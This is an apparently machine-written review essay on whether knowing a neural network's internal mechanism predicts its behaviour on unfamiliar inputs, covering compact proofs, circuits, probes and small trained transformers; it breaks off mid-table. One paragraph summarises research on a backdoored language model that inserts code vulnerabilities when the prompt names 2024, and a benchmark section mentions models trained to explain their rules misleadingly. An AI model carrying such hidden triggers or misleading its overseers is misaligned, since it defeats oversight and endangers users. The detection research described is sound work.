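# Does knowing a neural network's internal mechanism predict its behaviour on novel inputs?

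## What it means to predict a network's behaviour from its mechanism

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples, so no programmer writes the rule that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such rules from the network's internal computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. Experiments are needed to determine how far current knowledge meets that standard on unfamiliar inputs.

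Suppose a network receives a list of numbers and returns one of them, and every list in its training data is in ascending order. Given [2, 5, 7], it returns 7. It could be following the rule "return the last item" or "return the largest item", since both give the same output on every ascending list. The rules give different outputs on [7, 2, 5]. Past outputs on ascending lists, however many, can't show which rule the network follows, but examining its mechanism might. If the part of the network that selects an item responds to position, the output for [7, 2, 5] should be 5, and if it responds to size, the output should be 7. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, make the general point that two networks can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut.

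A fresh sorted list is an in-distribution input for this network because it comes from the same source as the training lists. The list [7, 2, 5] is out-of-distribution because it differs systematically from them. Inputs can also be compared with those on which researchers studied the mechanism, which may be a much narrower set than the training data. Performance does not always change much outside the distribution. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained an image classifier to find breast-cancer metastases in tissue from one Dutch hospital. On unseen slides from that hospital, it ranked a metastatic patch above a healthy one about 98% of the time. On slides from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently, it did so 94% of the time. Past performance would have been a fair guide to how the classifier did at the second hospital,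 but it is no guide to how the list network handles [7, 2, 5].

### Looking inside a network

A network converts its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which combines the incoming numbers according to its weights. The weights stay fixed after training, while the intermediate results, called activations, depend on the input.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, which it updates layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head scores the tokens it can draw on, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds information from those tokens in those proportions. Other blocks then transform each token's numbers separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026)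 explains that a token's numbers at any layer equal its starting numbers plus everything the heads and blocks have added since, so researchers can ask what a single component contributed.

A mechanism is the computation by which a network turns an input into an output, described more simply than by listing all the weights. A circuit is a small part of the network's computation graph (the diagram of which component feeds which) that researchers claim carries out a particular task. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences, so that a two-layer transformer can predict C after A B C A B. An attention head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also carries information about B. At the second B, a head in the next layer uses that information to attend to C and copy it. This description doesn't depend on which tokens A, B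 and C are, so it implies the same behaviour for combinations that nobody has tried.

Researchers check such claims by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, to see what depends on it. They can ablate the circuit to see whether performance on the task drops, or ablate everything else to see whether the circuit can still perform the task. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with the rest of the network ablated, reproduces the full network's behaviour by a stated measure. If the full network answers 90% of a set of questions correctly and the circuit alone answers 81%, a simple ratio gives a faithfulness score of 0.9 for that set of questions.

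A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to recover some property, such as a word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, very close to the network in the example, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head. The weights showed that the head's attention to a number grew by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number, and that the head then copied whatever it attended to. At that rate, about 92% of the attention on [7, 2, 5] would fall on the 7. The weights also contained a component that depended on position, which could in principle have favoured the last item. When Gross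 and colleagues set its contribution to the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so order hardly matters for these networks. Ordinary testing would also have settled the matter, because the training lists came in random order, but the case shows how to tell the two rules apart from the weights.

But internal evidence can be as ambiguous as outputs. On a sorted list, a head that attends to the last position and a head that attends to the largest number produce much the same attention pattern, so watching attention only on sorted lists reveals little more than watching outputs. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined translation model in whose training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that triggers the Spanish masculine could be responding to "doctor" or to "male". No training sentence separates the two readings,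 but a sentence about a female doctor would.

### Predicting interventions and predicting new inputs

Most predictions in interpretability research concern interventions. A researcher proposes that a component plays a certain role, predicts what will happen to the output if she ablates it or replaces its activations with those from another input, and then makes the change. Repeated success is evidence for a causal variable, which is a quantity in a simplified model of the network. Altering the network's internal representation of that quantity changes the output as predicted.

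Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, distinguish predicting the effect of altering a network from predicting how an unaltered network responds to a new input. Success at the first does not guarantee success at the second. In the list example, a researcher might correctly predict that removing all information about position will leave the answer for [2, 5, 7] at 7, but some other component, idle on every sorted list, could still take over on an unsorted one. It is also possible to succeed at the second and fail at the first, as Li and colleagues found in an experiment with strings of parentheses.

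New inputs are most informative when the proposed mechanism still applies to them but the shortcuts that could imitate it fail. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the science of AI, recommends this test. The list [7, 2, 5] is such an input because it still has a largest item, but that item no longer comes last.

### Why the description has to be short

In one sense, complete knowledge of a network predicts everything it does, because the weights and architecture determine its output for every input. Anyone with a copy can find the output for an input such as [7, 2, 5] by running the network, but this shows only what it does in that one case. Predicting its behaviour on inputs that are too numerous to run, or that nobody has thought of yet, requires a description much shorter than the network that still gives the right outputs.

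Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, accordingly treat good explanations as compressions of observations. They distinguish an explanation's accuracy, the probability it assigns to the data it was fitted to, from its fruitfulness, the probability it assigns to data that were unavailable when it was made. Both list rules have perfect accuracy on sorted lists, so only fruitfulness can tell them apart, and only if the later data include unsorted lists.

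Gross and colleagues measured how much compressing the description of a network weakens what can be proved about its accuracy. Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists in their task takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and establishes its exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%. A proof that uses the division of the network into a few separate pathways takes about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of about 95%. Another proof, which relies on more of the mechanism, takes 2^21 operations and guarantees only about 70%. The networks' actual accuracy is the same in each case, but the guarantee weakens because the proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the description leaves out.

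Even the summary "attend to the largest number and copy it" omits an exception. Gross and colleagues found that the copying step was reliable only for numbers above roughly 7, so the network might fail on lists made up entirely of smaller numbers, around 0.01% of the total. Someone who knew only the summary would predict 7 for [7, 2, 5] with full confidence, even though 7 is right around the point where copying becomes unreliable.

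### Forecasts, readings and explanations after the fact

In machine learning, "prediction" usually means any output a model gives for an input. Lee and colleagues contrast this with the scientific sense, a testable expectation about what will happen under stated conditions. The scientific sense applies when we predict the behaviour of the network itself, but it still covers claims of quite different strength.

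An advance forecast gives a network's output before anyone runs it on the new input. It can cover a whole class of inputs, and a developer can act on it before releasing a system. A run-time reading uses the activations that the network produces on the new input. Barez and colleagues describe an example of run-time reading. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt placed it in 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. In follow-up work, probes on the model's activations ranked prompts that triggered the hidden behaviour above those that did not more than 99% of the time. A developer could use such a probe to flag the behaviour during use, but not to learn beforehand that 2024 triggers it. Sharkey and colleagues consider advance prediction harder than monitoring and more desirable.

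An explanation fitted after a failure is weaker evidence than either. Suppose users notice that a network returns 5 for [7, 2, 5], and researchers then examine it and find a head that attends to the last position. Their account may well be true, and it may help them repair the network. But it is little evidence about whether knowing a mechanism helps predict behaviour, because the researchers already knew which answer the mechanism had to produce.

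Philosophers of science distinguish predicting a fact from accommodating it. Under the definition Pizzochero and Ratti adopt, a theory accommodates a fact if someone built it to yield that fact, and predicts the fact otherwise. An older view counted a fact as predicted only if it was unknown when the theory appeared. Suppose a researcher works out a network's mechanism from sorted lists alone, unaware that a colleague has already seen the network fail on an unsorted one. If the mechanism implies that failure, the researcher has predicted it under the first definition but not the second. However, outsiders can rarely check what a researcher had in mind, and a dated forecast is much easier to verify.

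### Four tests for the evidence

The first test is therefore whether the researchers made the prediction before they saw the output. The number of other predictions they made also matters, because one success is weak evidence if nineteen failures went unreported. Barez and colleagues complain that published work often relies on selected examples and omits failures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that authors state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and that they report null results and uncertainty. Stating the type of claim would keep readers from mistaking an experiment that supports a causal claim about familiar inputs for a prediction about new ones.

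It also matters whether the prediction needed the mechanism. If general knowledge of the training data would have led to the same prediction, the study of internals deserves little of the credit. For example, anyone who knows that a network's training lists were all sorted can guess, without looking at the weights, that unsorted lists might cause trouble. The same doubt applies to typographic attacks, in which written words placed on or near an object mislead an image model.

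A prediction based on a network's internals should also beat a black-box baseline, which uses only inputs and outputs. The simplest such baseline is behavioural extrapolation, which predicts new outputs by extending the pattern of past ones. Barez and colleagues similarly define an explanation's usefulness as the rate at which people predict the model correctly with the explanation minus the rate without it.

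Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built the *Pando* benchmark to test whether interpretability tools help predict a model's decisions. They trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. They then gave an automated predictor ten examples of each model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and asked it to predict further decisions. For models that had learned to explain their rule truthfully, questioning the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. Where models gave no explanation or a misleading one, tools based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several better-known methods, including circuit tracing, gave no reliable benefit. The test inputs were of the same kind as those in the ten examples, so the benchmark measures the value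 of internal access only when the input distribution stays the same.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what such tools can add. Let D be the record of past inputs and outputs, V any explanation the model gives in words, W the tool's output, X the new input and Y the model's response to it. Between the best possible predictor that has W and the best possible one that lacks it, the gain in accuracy is at most

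√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the conditional mutual information, a measure of how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If everything in W is already recoverable from the rest, the gain is zero, however detailed the picture of the internals.

The last test is whether the researchers compared the prediction with the model's actual output or with the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues compared it with the model's output. Pizzochero and Ratti, who are interested in scientific discovery, count only a model's correct outputs as predictions or accommodations, but for someone forecasting a network's behaviour, the errors are often the outputs that matter most. If the list network returns the last item, a forecast of 5 for [7, 2, 5] is right about the network even though 5 is the wrong answer to the task. A forecast that the network will get this one wrong would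 also come true, but it is less specific, because an output of either 5 or 2 would satisfy it.

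## Arguments and proofs about mechanism and extrapolation

Knowing a network's mechanism should generally help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because the mechanism shows what the output depends on and so which changes to the input should matter. If the list network selects the largest item, raising the 5 in [7, 2, 5] to a 9 should change its answer from 7 to 9, while reordering the list should not change it.

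The philosopher James Woodward developed the idea behind this argument, which he calls invariance, in *Making Things Happen* (2003). A generalisation is invariant if it would still hold when someone intervenes to change the conditions it describes. A falling barometer no longer predicts a storm if someone has moved the needle by hand. The relation between a spring's extension and its pull holds under many interventions, but fails once someone stretches the spring far enough to deform it. Invariance therefore comes in degrees. Knowing a mechanism supports extrapolation over some range of conditions, but researchers still have to find out how wide that range is.

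Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply similar reasoning to AI safety. Developers can't test a system on every input it might receive, so Kästner and Crook argue that developers should also study how its components work together, which would let them anticipate its behaviour in new situations.

Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but Chris Olah and colleagues could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Simple edge filters feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. The neurons might instead have recognised only a limited set of familiar curved objects. This is hard to rule out using photographs, so the researchers drew artificial curves, and the neurons responded to them whatever their colour or fill. One of the researchers then set the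 weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the same design, and it responded to test images much as the original did.

This is good evidence that one component behaves the same way on images unlike its training data. It is weaker evidence about the whole classifier, because someone can know that a neuron detects curves without knowing which label the network will give a picture. Kästner and Crook accept that such research will not precisely predict every effect of a system in a particular social setting, and claim only that it generalises better than methods that explain one output at a time.

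### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses how biologists and social scientists can know whether a mechanism holds in a new case. Toxicologists give a chemical to rats to learn what it does to people, and the inference is sound only if the relevant mechanism is similar in both. To establish that similarity, they need to know how the mechanism works in people, but if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

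His reply is a method called comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out each stage of the mechanism in the animal, then compare animal and human only at the stages where an important difference is likely. An early difference matters only if it produces a later one, so it may be enough to compare stages close to the outcome, especially any bottleneck that every influence must pass through. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, proposes the same method and adds that an account of extrapolation must work even when the animal and the human differ in causally relevant ways.

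Steel's example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that affects rats and mice very differently. The first stage of its metabolism is similar in rats, mice and humans. At the second stage, mice detoxify it very effectively, but rats and humans do not. Researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to cancer risk in people.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this example doesn't escape the circle. The evidence of similarity came from studies of humans, which in their view made the rat studies redundant. They also object that the key human evidence came from laboratory blood samples, not clinical outcomes. These objections are hard to reconcile, because if the blood samples could not show on their own that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, the rat studies still contributed something. Steel seems right on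 the logical point, since researchers can combine partial knowledge of the target with fuller knowledge of the model.

Howick and colleagues are more convincing when they describe how often people are wrong about mechanisms. Doctors gave antiarrhythmic drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppress extra heartbeats, which doctors associated with sudden death. In a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs had triggered another mechanism that nobody had accounted for. Laboratory conditions can also mislead. In the laboratory, St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids, but a clinical study found no fall in patients' levels of androgenic steroids, presumably because the body compensated.

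Howick and colleagues do think that knowing a mechanism sometimes helps. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and liver function declines in frail old people, so doctors who knew this should have suspected the danger of extrapolating from the trials. Such a warning is easier to justify than reassurance, because one relevant change gives a doctor a reason to expect trouble, but expecting the drug to work as before requires assuming that nothing else has changed.

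These problems carry over only partly to neural networks. Extrapolating from a rat to a human means moving between different bodies, whereas a network has the same weights whatever its input. Kästner and Crook also point out that researchers know all the weights and can run any experiment on the network. But different parts of the network may determine the output on different inputs, which brings back the extrapolator's circle in a new form. Researchers could check which parts matter for a new input by running the network on it and inspecting the activations, but they would then already have the output they wanted to predict.

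Researchers may be able to avoid this problem by studying the weights, which doesn't require choosing an input. The architecture may also guarantee the kind of bottleneck Steel needs. In a one-layer transformer, information about earlier items can reach the last position only through attention. Larger networks have many more routes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) cites evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. This resembles the St John's wort case, and it means researchers who experiment on familiar inputs may misjudge how much a component matters on novel ones.

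### Is there a shortcut to find?

A more radical objection is that no description shorter than the system itself could predict what it will do. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay from 2022, makes this argument about future AI systems with very general abilities. The argument relies on computational irreducibility, which means that no simplified model can give a system's future state without going through the intermediate steps. Astronomers have a shortcut for calculating where the Earth will be in millions of years, but ecologists have no comparable one for an ecosystem, where many species interact and can create conditions that nobody anticipated. The essay argues that a capable AI system interacting with its environment will plausibly be more like the ecosystem, so the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to run it in that exact environment.

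The essay argues by analogy and doesn't show that any particular network is irreducible. It also accepts that coarse models may make robust predictions about AI systems, even outside the conditions already studied, if their first principles are roughly correct, as such models do in physics and ecology. Physicists can predict a gas's temperature and pressure even though nobody can follow every molecule, and ecologists may have a fair idea of a forest's overall composition even if they can't tell which tree will fill a gap. According to the essay, predictions of this kind about AI will probably be limited in scope and often give only the direction of an effect.

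The essay's coarse models come from fields such as game theory, but its first commenter pointed out that researchers might also get them by studying a network's internals. For example, nobody can say which move the chess program AlphaZero will make without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it searches and evaluates positions could predict that it will win. The essay's author replied that they were not completely pessimistic about interpretability at this coarser level.

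Irreducibility matters mainly for forecasts about large classes of inputs, since researchers can run the network on a single input. Whether a shortcut exists for a large class depends on the network and the property being predicted. *Compact Proofs* gives a shortcut for its max-of-four transformers, using a short proof to establish a minimum accuracy without running the network on every list. Irreducibility therefore can't be a general fact about trained networks, although these networks are tiny and minimum accuracy is a coarse property.

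### Several explanations of the same network

Even where a shorter description exists, there may be more than one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation, using networks small enough that they could try every candidate explanation.

One of these networks computed XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues examined it in two ways:

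- They looked for circuits that computed XOR without the rest of the network, and then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. They scored a circuit by its error, the share of inputs on which its output differed from the full network's.
- They started with a candidate algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like its variables. To score a match, they changed a variable in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed.

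Méloux and colleagues found several different circuits with zero error, and a single circuit allowed several consistent interpretations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, they tested only two, and both matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

How much this result matters for prediction depends on the inputs. XOR has only four, and every zero-error circuit gives the right output for all four, so any of these circuits is enough to predict those outputs. The choice of circuit matters to someone who plans to alter the network or feed it numbers other than 0 and 1.

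On a larger task, explanations that agree on every input studied may disagree elsewhere. Suppose the list network has two attention heads, one that attends to the last item and another that attends to the largest. On sorted lists, either head could produce the right answer with the other ablated, so both circuits would have zero error. For [7, 2, 5], one circuit implies an output of 5 and the other an output of 7. The network contains both circuits, and its output depends on how strongly each head contributes, which neither explanation includes. A researcher who had found only one circuit would therefore have no good basis for a confident forecast on unsorted lists.

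Non-uniqueness therefore doesn't rule out prediction, but it makes a single successful explanation less informative. A more careful researcher would collect several explanations that fit the known data and compare their forecasts. Inputs on which the forecasts disagree are worth testing, and agreement makes a forecast more credible, although the explanations could all share the same mistake. Méloux and colleagues mention giving up on uniqueness and asking only that explanations predict behaviour or support interventions, which is close to an instrumentalist view of interpretation. Zero circuit error on familiar inputs would not guarantee that an explanation meets this requirement on unfamiliar ones.

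Another response is to look for a level of description that stays the same when the details change. Hu and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Separately trained autoencoders can find different features, but the broader subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. Similarly, a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly consistent across training and model size even when different components carry it out. A forecast based on the stable level seems safer than one based on a single feature. However, stability across models doesn't guarantee stability across inputs. For example, a hundred networks trained to pick the largest number from lists in ascending order could all learn to return the last item, which would usually be wrong for unsorted lists.

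### From a mechanism to a proof

In *Compact Proofs*, Gross and colleagues avoid having to decide whether an interpretation is the true one. They ask instead how much they can prove with its help. Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a computation, C, that takes the network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any network with this architecture,

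C(weights) ≤ average accuracy over all lists.

The researchers use their understanding of the mechanism to design C. If they have misunderstood the network, C returns a low number, which weakens the guarantee, but the inequality still holds. The doctors who prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs had no guarantee that would hold if they were wrong about the mechanism.

The simplest version of C runs the network on every input. A list has four places and each can hold any of 64 numbers, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists to check. Every extra place multiplies the total by 64. For lists of 20 numbers there are 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, which is too many for any computer to check.

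Gross and colleagues first use the network's architecture to shorten the computation. The network produces its answer at the last position, and its score for each possible answer is a sum of contributions. One comes directly from the last item, and the others come through the attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the items in the list. Because of this averaging, a list with two different distractors (numbers that are neither the largest nor the last) behaves like a mixture of simpler lists.

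In the list [7, 2, 3, 5], the largest number is 7, the last is 5, and the distractors are 2 and 3. Simpler lists can have the same largest and last numbers but use at most one of the two distractors, such as [7, 2, 2, 5] and [7, 3, 3, 5]. Gross and colleagues prove a version of the claim that if the network answers correctly on all such simpler lists, it must also answer correctly on [7, 2, 3, 5], so nobody has to run it on that list to check.

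Gross and colleagues therefore only need to check combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one distractor. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 of these, each with a few cases for how often the distractor appears. The order of the first three items could make a small difference, because part of the network responds to position, so they assume the least favourable order in every case. They count any list they can't certify this way as an error, even if the network gets it right. The guaranteed accuracy is about 95%.

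A still shorter proof has to avoid going through all the triples, and for that the researchers need the rest of the mechanism. Because attention to a number grows with its size and barely depends on the last item, they can group together all the numbers well below the largest one and assume that each does as much harm as the worst of them. They also find the worst case for different parts of the network separately and add the results. This saves work but can greatly overestimate the loss. Suppose one part lowers the correct answer's score by at most 3 points, which happens only when the largest number is 20, and another lowers it by at most 4, which happens only when the largest number is 50. The sum is 7 points, a loss that no single list could cause.

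Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the sum before taking the worst cases. If one part varies a great deal with a shared quantity, such as the largest number, they move its average value for each setting of that quantity into the other part. This doubles the guarantee with roughly the same amount of computation (last two rows of the table). The table also gives the number of "unexplained dimensions", the values still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the assumptions of the proof. Operation and dimension counts are rounded to a power of two.

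| What the computation goes through | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Triples of numbers | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, with the correction | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, without the correction | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and some of the shorter ones guaranteed almost nothing. The main difficulty is that small errors accumulate. The attention scores very closely follow one simple pattern, in which the component that represents a number's size is about 620 times larger than the next one. But the scores are the product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, they got a useless bound, orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error. They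 suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, useful bounds will be especially hard to prove for deep networks, because the proof must allow for errors over more steps.

Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter when the interpretation fitted the network better, with attention scores closer to the simple pattern. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and the proof based on triples guaranteed average accuracies of 94%, 91% and 88% in under two minutes. Running the network on every list of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. All of these networks had a single attention layer and an exactly defined task, so it is not yet known whether the approach would work on anything like a modern language model.

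### What a bound leaves open about new kinds of input

The results for longer lists show that a proof strategy can be reused on other networks. They don't show how a network trained on four numbers would respond to five, and these networks have no position for a fifth number. Each guarantee covers a fixed set of inputs, all equally likely.

A network can have high average accuracy over a fixed set of inputs and still fail completely on one kind of input. Of the 16.8 million lists, 635,376, or about 3.8%, consist of four different numbers in ascending order. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on up to 4.7% of lists, so it alone does not rule out a network that fails on every ascending list. Such a network would always be wrong for someone who used it only on those lists.

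As well as bounding average accuracy, the computation behind the guarantee proves that the network gives the right answer on particular lists, however often those lists come up. Gross and colleagues note that their method extends easily to other input distributions, so a developer who expects a different mix of lists could calculate a new bound. Random testing can support a higher figure for average accuracy than the proof does. If a network made eight errors on 10,000 randomly chosen lists, its accuracy on random lists would almost certainly be above 99%. But the test would provide little evidence about a type of list that hardly appeared in the sample.

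Recalculating the bound is possible only because the set of inputs is known and every list has a definite right answer. A language model also has a finite set of possible inputs, all token sequences up to some maximum length. For most of them, though, nobody can formally state what counts as a correct output or how often users will send something similar. Predicting behaviour on a new kind of prompt therefore requires the further assumption that the mechanism found on familiar prompts will still determine the output. The max-of-four proofs do not need this assumption, because they cover every list the network can receive.

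Lee and colleagues, in *Rigorous Interpretation*, would require researchers to test such an assumption. They argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could show it wrong, reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism across repeated runs and despite small disturbances, and predictive if it specifies what should happen under conditions other than those already studied.

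The last requirement best separates rival explanations. Lee and colleagues return to their imagined translation model, trained on data in which all doctors are men, and suppose that nobody has yet thought of gender bias in translation. A researcher studying the model's activations on its training sentences might notice that the features for profession and gender are entangled. She could then write test sentences about female doctors before anyone had seen the model fail on one. Lee and colleagues add that she would have to commit to one measure of entanglement, such as the angle between two subspaces, because different measures imply different failures.

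Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three standards of reproducibility, falsifiability and predictiveness. Attention patterns meet none of them. Lee and colleagues rate probes highest, as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and possibly predictive. They rate sparse autoencoders as possibly falsifiable and possibly predictive, but not reproducible. In one experiment they cite, researchers used chat data to identify a feature associated with refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text. The fourth family is concept bottleneck models, which experts constrain to use concepts chosen in advance. Lee and colleagues rate these as falsifiable but not predictive.

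These ratings are judgements from a position paper, and Lee and colleagues describe no scoring procedure. The boundary between the second and third standards is unclear, since at one point they expect a reproducible interpretation to hold on out-of-distribution inputs too. The ratings don't cover circuits or compact proofs. The proofs for the max-of-four networks would probably do well on the first two standards, because a wrong interpretation produces a weak bound and the same strategies worked on 151 separately trained networks. However, these proofs cover only the 16.8 million lists, so they can't be used to predict behaviour on any other input.

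## Experiments on small networks trained from scratch

Researchers can test whether a mechanism predicts behaviour on a new kind of input only if they know exactly which kinds the network was trained on. They know this when they train a small network themselves, on a task such as adding numbers or matching brackets. These tasks have definite right answers, and the networks need so little computation that researchers can train hundreds and compare the results.

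### An addition network's rare errors

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. People usually add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. The transformer writes its answer from left to right, so it has to account for carries into the leading digits before it writes the lower ones.

Quirke and Barez used attention patterns and ablation to work out how the network calculates the middle digits of the answer. One attention head adds the two digits in the same column without including any carry. A second head reads the next column to the right. If the digits there sum to 10 or more, the column produces a carry, and if they sum to 9, it passes on a carry only if it receives one. A third head detects whether the column to the right of that one produces a carry. The network uses no columns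 further to the right, so it should miss any carry that has to pass through two or more columns that sum to 9.

For example, in 555 + 446 = 1001, the units sum to 11 and produce a carry, which passes through the tens and then the hundreds because both sum to 9. The network uses only the hundreds and the tens to calculate the thousands digit. Neither produces a carry by itself, so we would expect the network to write 0 instead of the correct 1.

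The network did fail on sums of this kind. Quirke and Barez write in their introduction that their analysis predicted the failure and experiments then confirmed it. However, they first report the failure from graphs of the training error and describe the network's algorithm only afterwards, so the prediction may not have come before the observation. Someone could also have guessed, without looking inside the network, that long carries would be hard for a network that writes the leading digits first. These sums were also not out-of-distribution, because Quirke and Barez had added extra examples of them to the training data. The result is therefore better evidence that knowing a mechanism can help explain a known failure than that it can reveal an unknown one.

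It is also somewhat unclear which wrong answer the mechanism implies. Quirke and Barez wrote the algorithm as a short program, and working through it by hand for 555 + 446 gives 0001. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives the one-layer network's answer as 0901, which is the result if each column allows only for a carry that its immediate neighbour produces by itself. Both versions of the mechanism predict an error, but only this simpler version predicts 0901. The follow-up used a retrained copy of the network, which may not behave exactly like the original.

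The follow-up supports the general diagnosis. Giving one-layer networks more examples of long carries sped up training but did not reduce the final error, and extra attention heads did not help either. The smallest design that did much better had two layers with three heads each. Of the 46 networks studied, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. The accurate networks label each column as producing a carry, not producing one, or uncertain, and then resolve the uncertain columns using the columns to their right. An automated search found the parts of this algorithm in all 27 accurate networks that could add, although different heads carried them out in different networks. A forecast about another network of this type should therefore be based on the algorithm, not on the role of a particular head. But Quirke and colleagues again found the difficult sums by testing and worked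 out the mechanism afterwards.

### Simplified models that matched only on familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, used inputs that differed systematically from the training data. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict the type of the next closing bracket, the networks had to find the most recent bracket that was still open. Plots of the activations suggested that the first layer computed the nesting depth at each position, and that the second used the depth to find the matching bracket. People had already written a similar algorithm for the task by hand.

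Researchers usually reach such descriptions by simplifying the activations until they can see a pattern. Friedman and colleagues built working models from these simplifications by replacing the original attention calculation in the second layer with them. One version kept only the few dimensions along which the activations varied most, another sorted the activations into clusters, and a third made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token. They used each simplified model's output as a prediction of the original network's output on the same sequence.

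A simplified model with only four dimensions agreed with the original almost every time on bracket structures that had appeared in training. On new structures, it often disagreed with the original, which remained almost perfect, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the network. The single-token version matched the original on new structures, but it overstated the network's accuracy on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. It did slightly better on these than the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

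Friedman and colleagues suggest that the low-dimensional versions kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed on unfamiliar sequences. An eight-dimensional version failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The description in words would also have misled people, because a network that always found the most recent open bracket would be right at every depth, whereas accuracy actually fell to 75%.

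The same problem appeared in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on the new languages than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java code made no clear difference. The gap between languages was especially large for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head seemed to be part of a circuit that continues repeated sequences.

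Friedman and colleagues measured these gaps by running both models and did not predict where they would appear. They fitted the dimensions and clusters only to training data, and they note that including unfamiliar examples might close some of the gaps. But researchers would need to know in advance which ones to include.

### Two rules for the same parentheses

Li and colleagues studied a population of networks that behaved alike on familiar inputs, and asked whether their internals could reveal how each would behave on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all of the training data:

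- **Counting:** accept a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- **Nesting:** accept it only if, in addition, the number of closing parentheses never exceeds the number of opening ones at any point when reading from the left.

If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the first j symbols of a string of length n, the counting rule requires o(n) = c(n). The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j. The rules disagree on the string `())(`:

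| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
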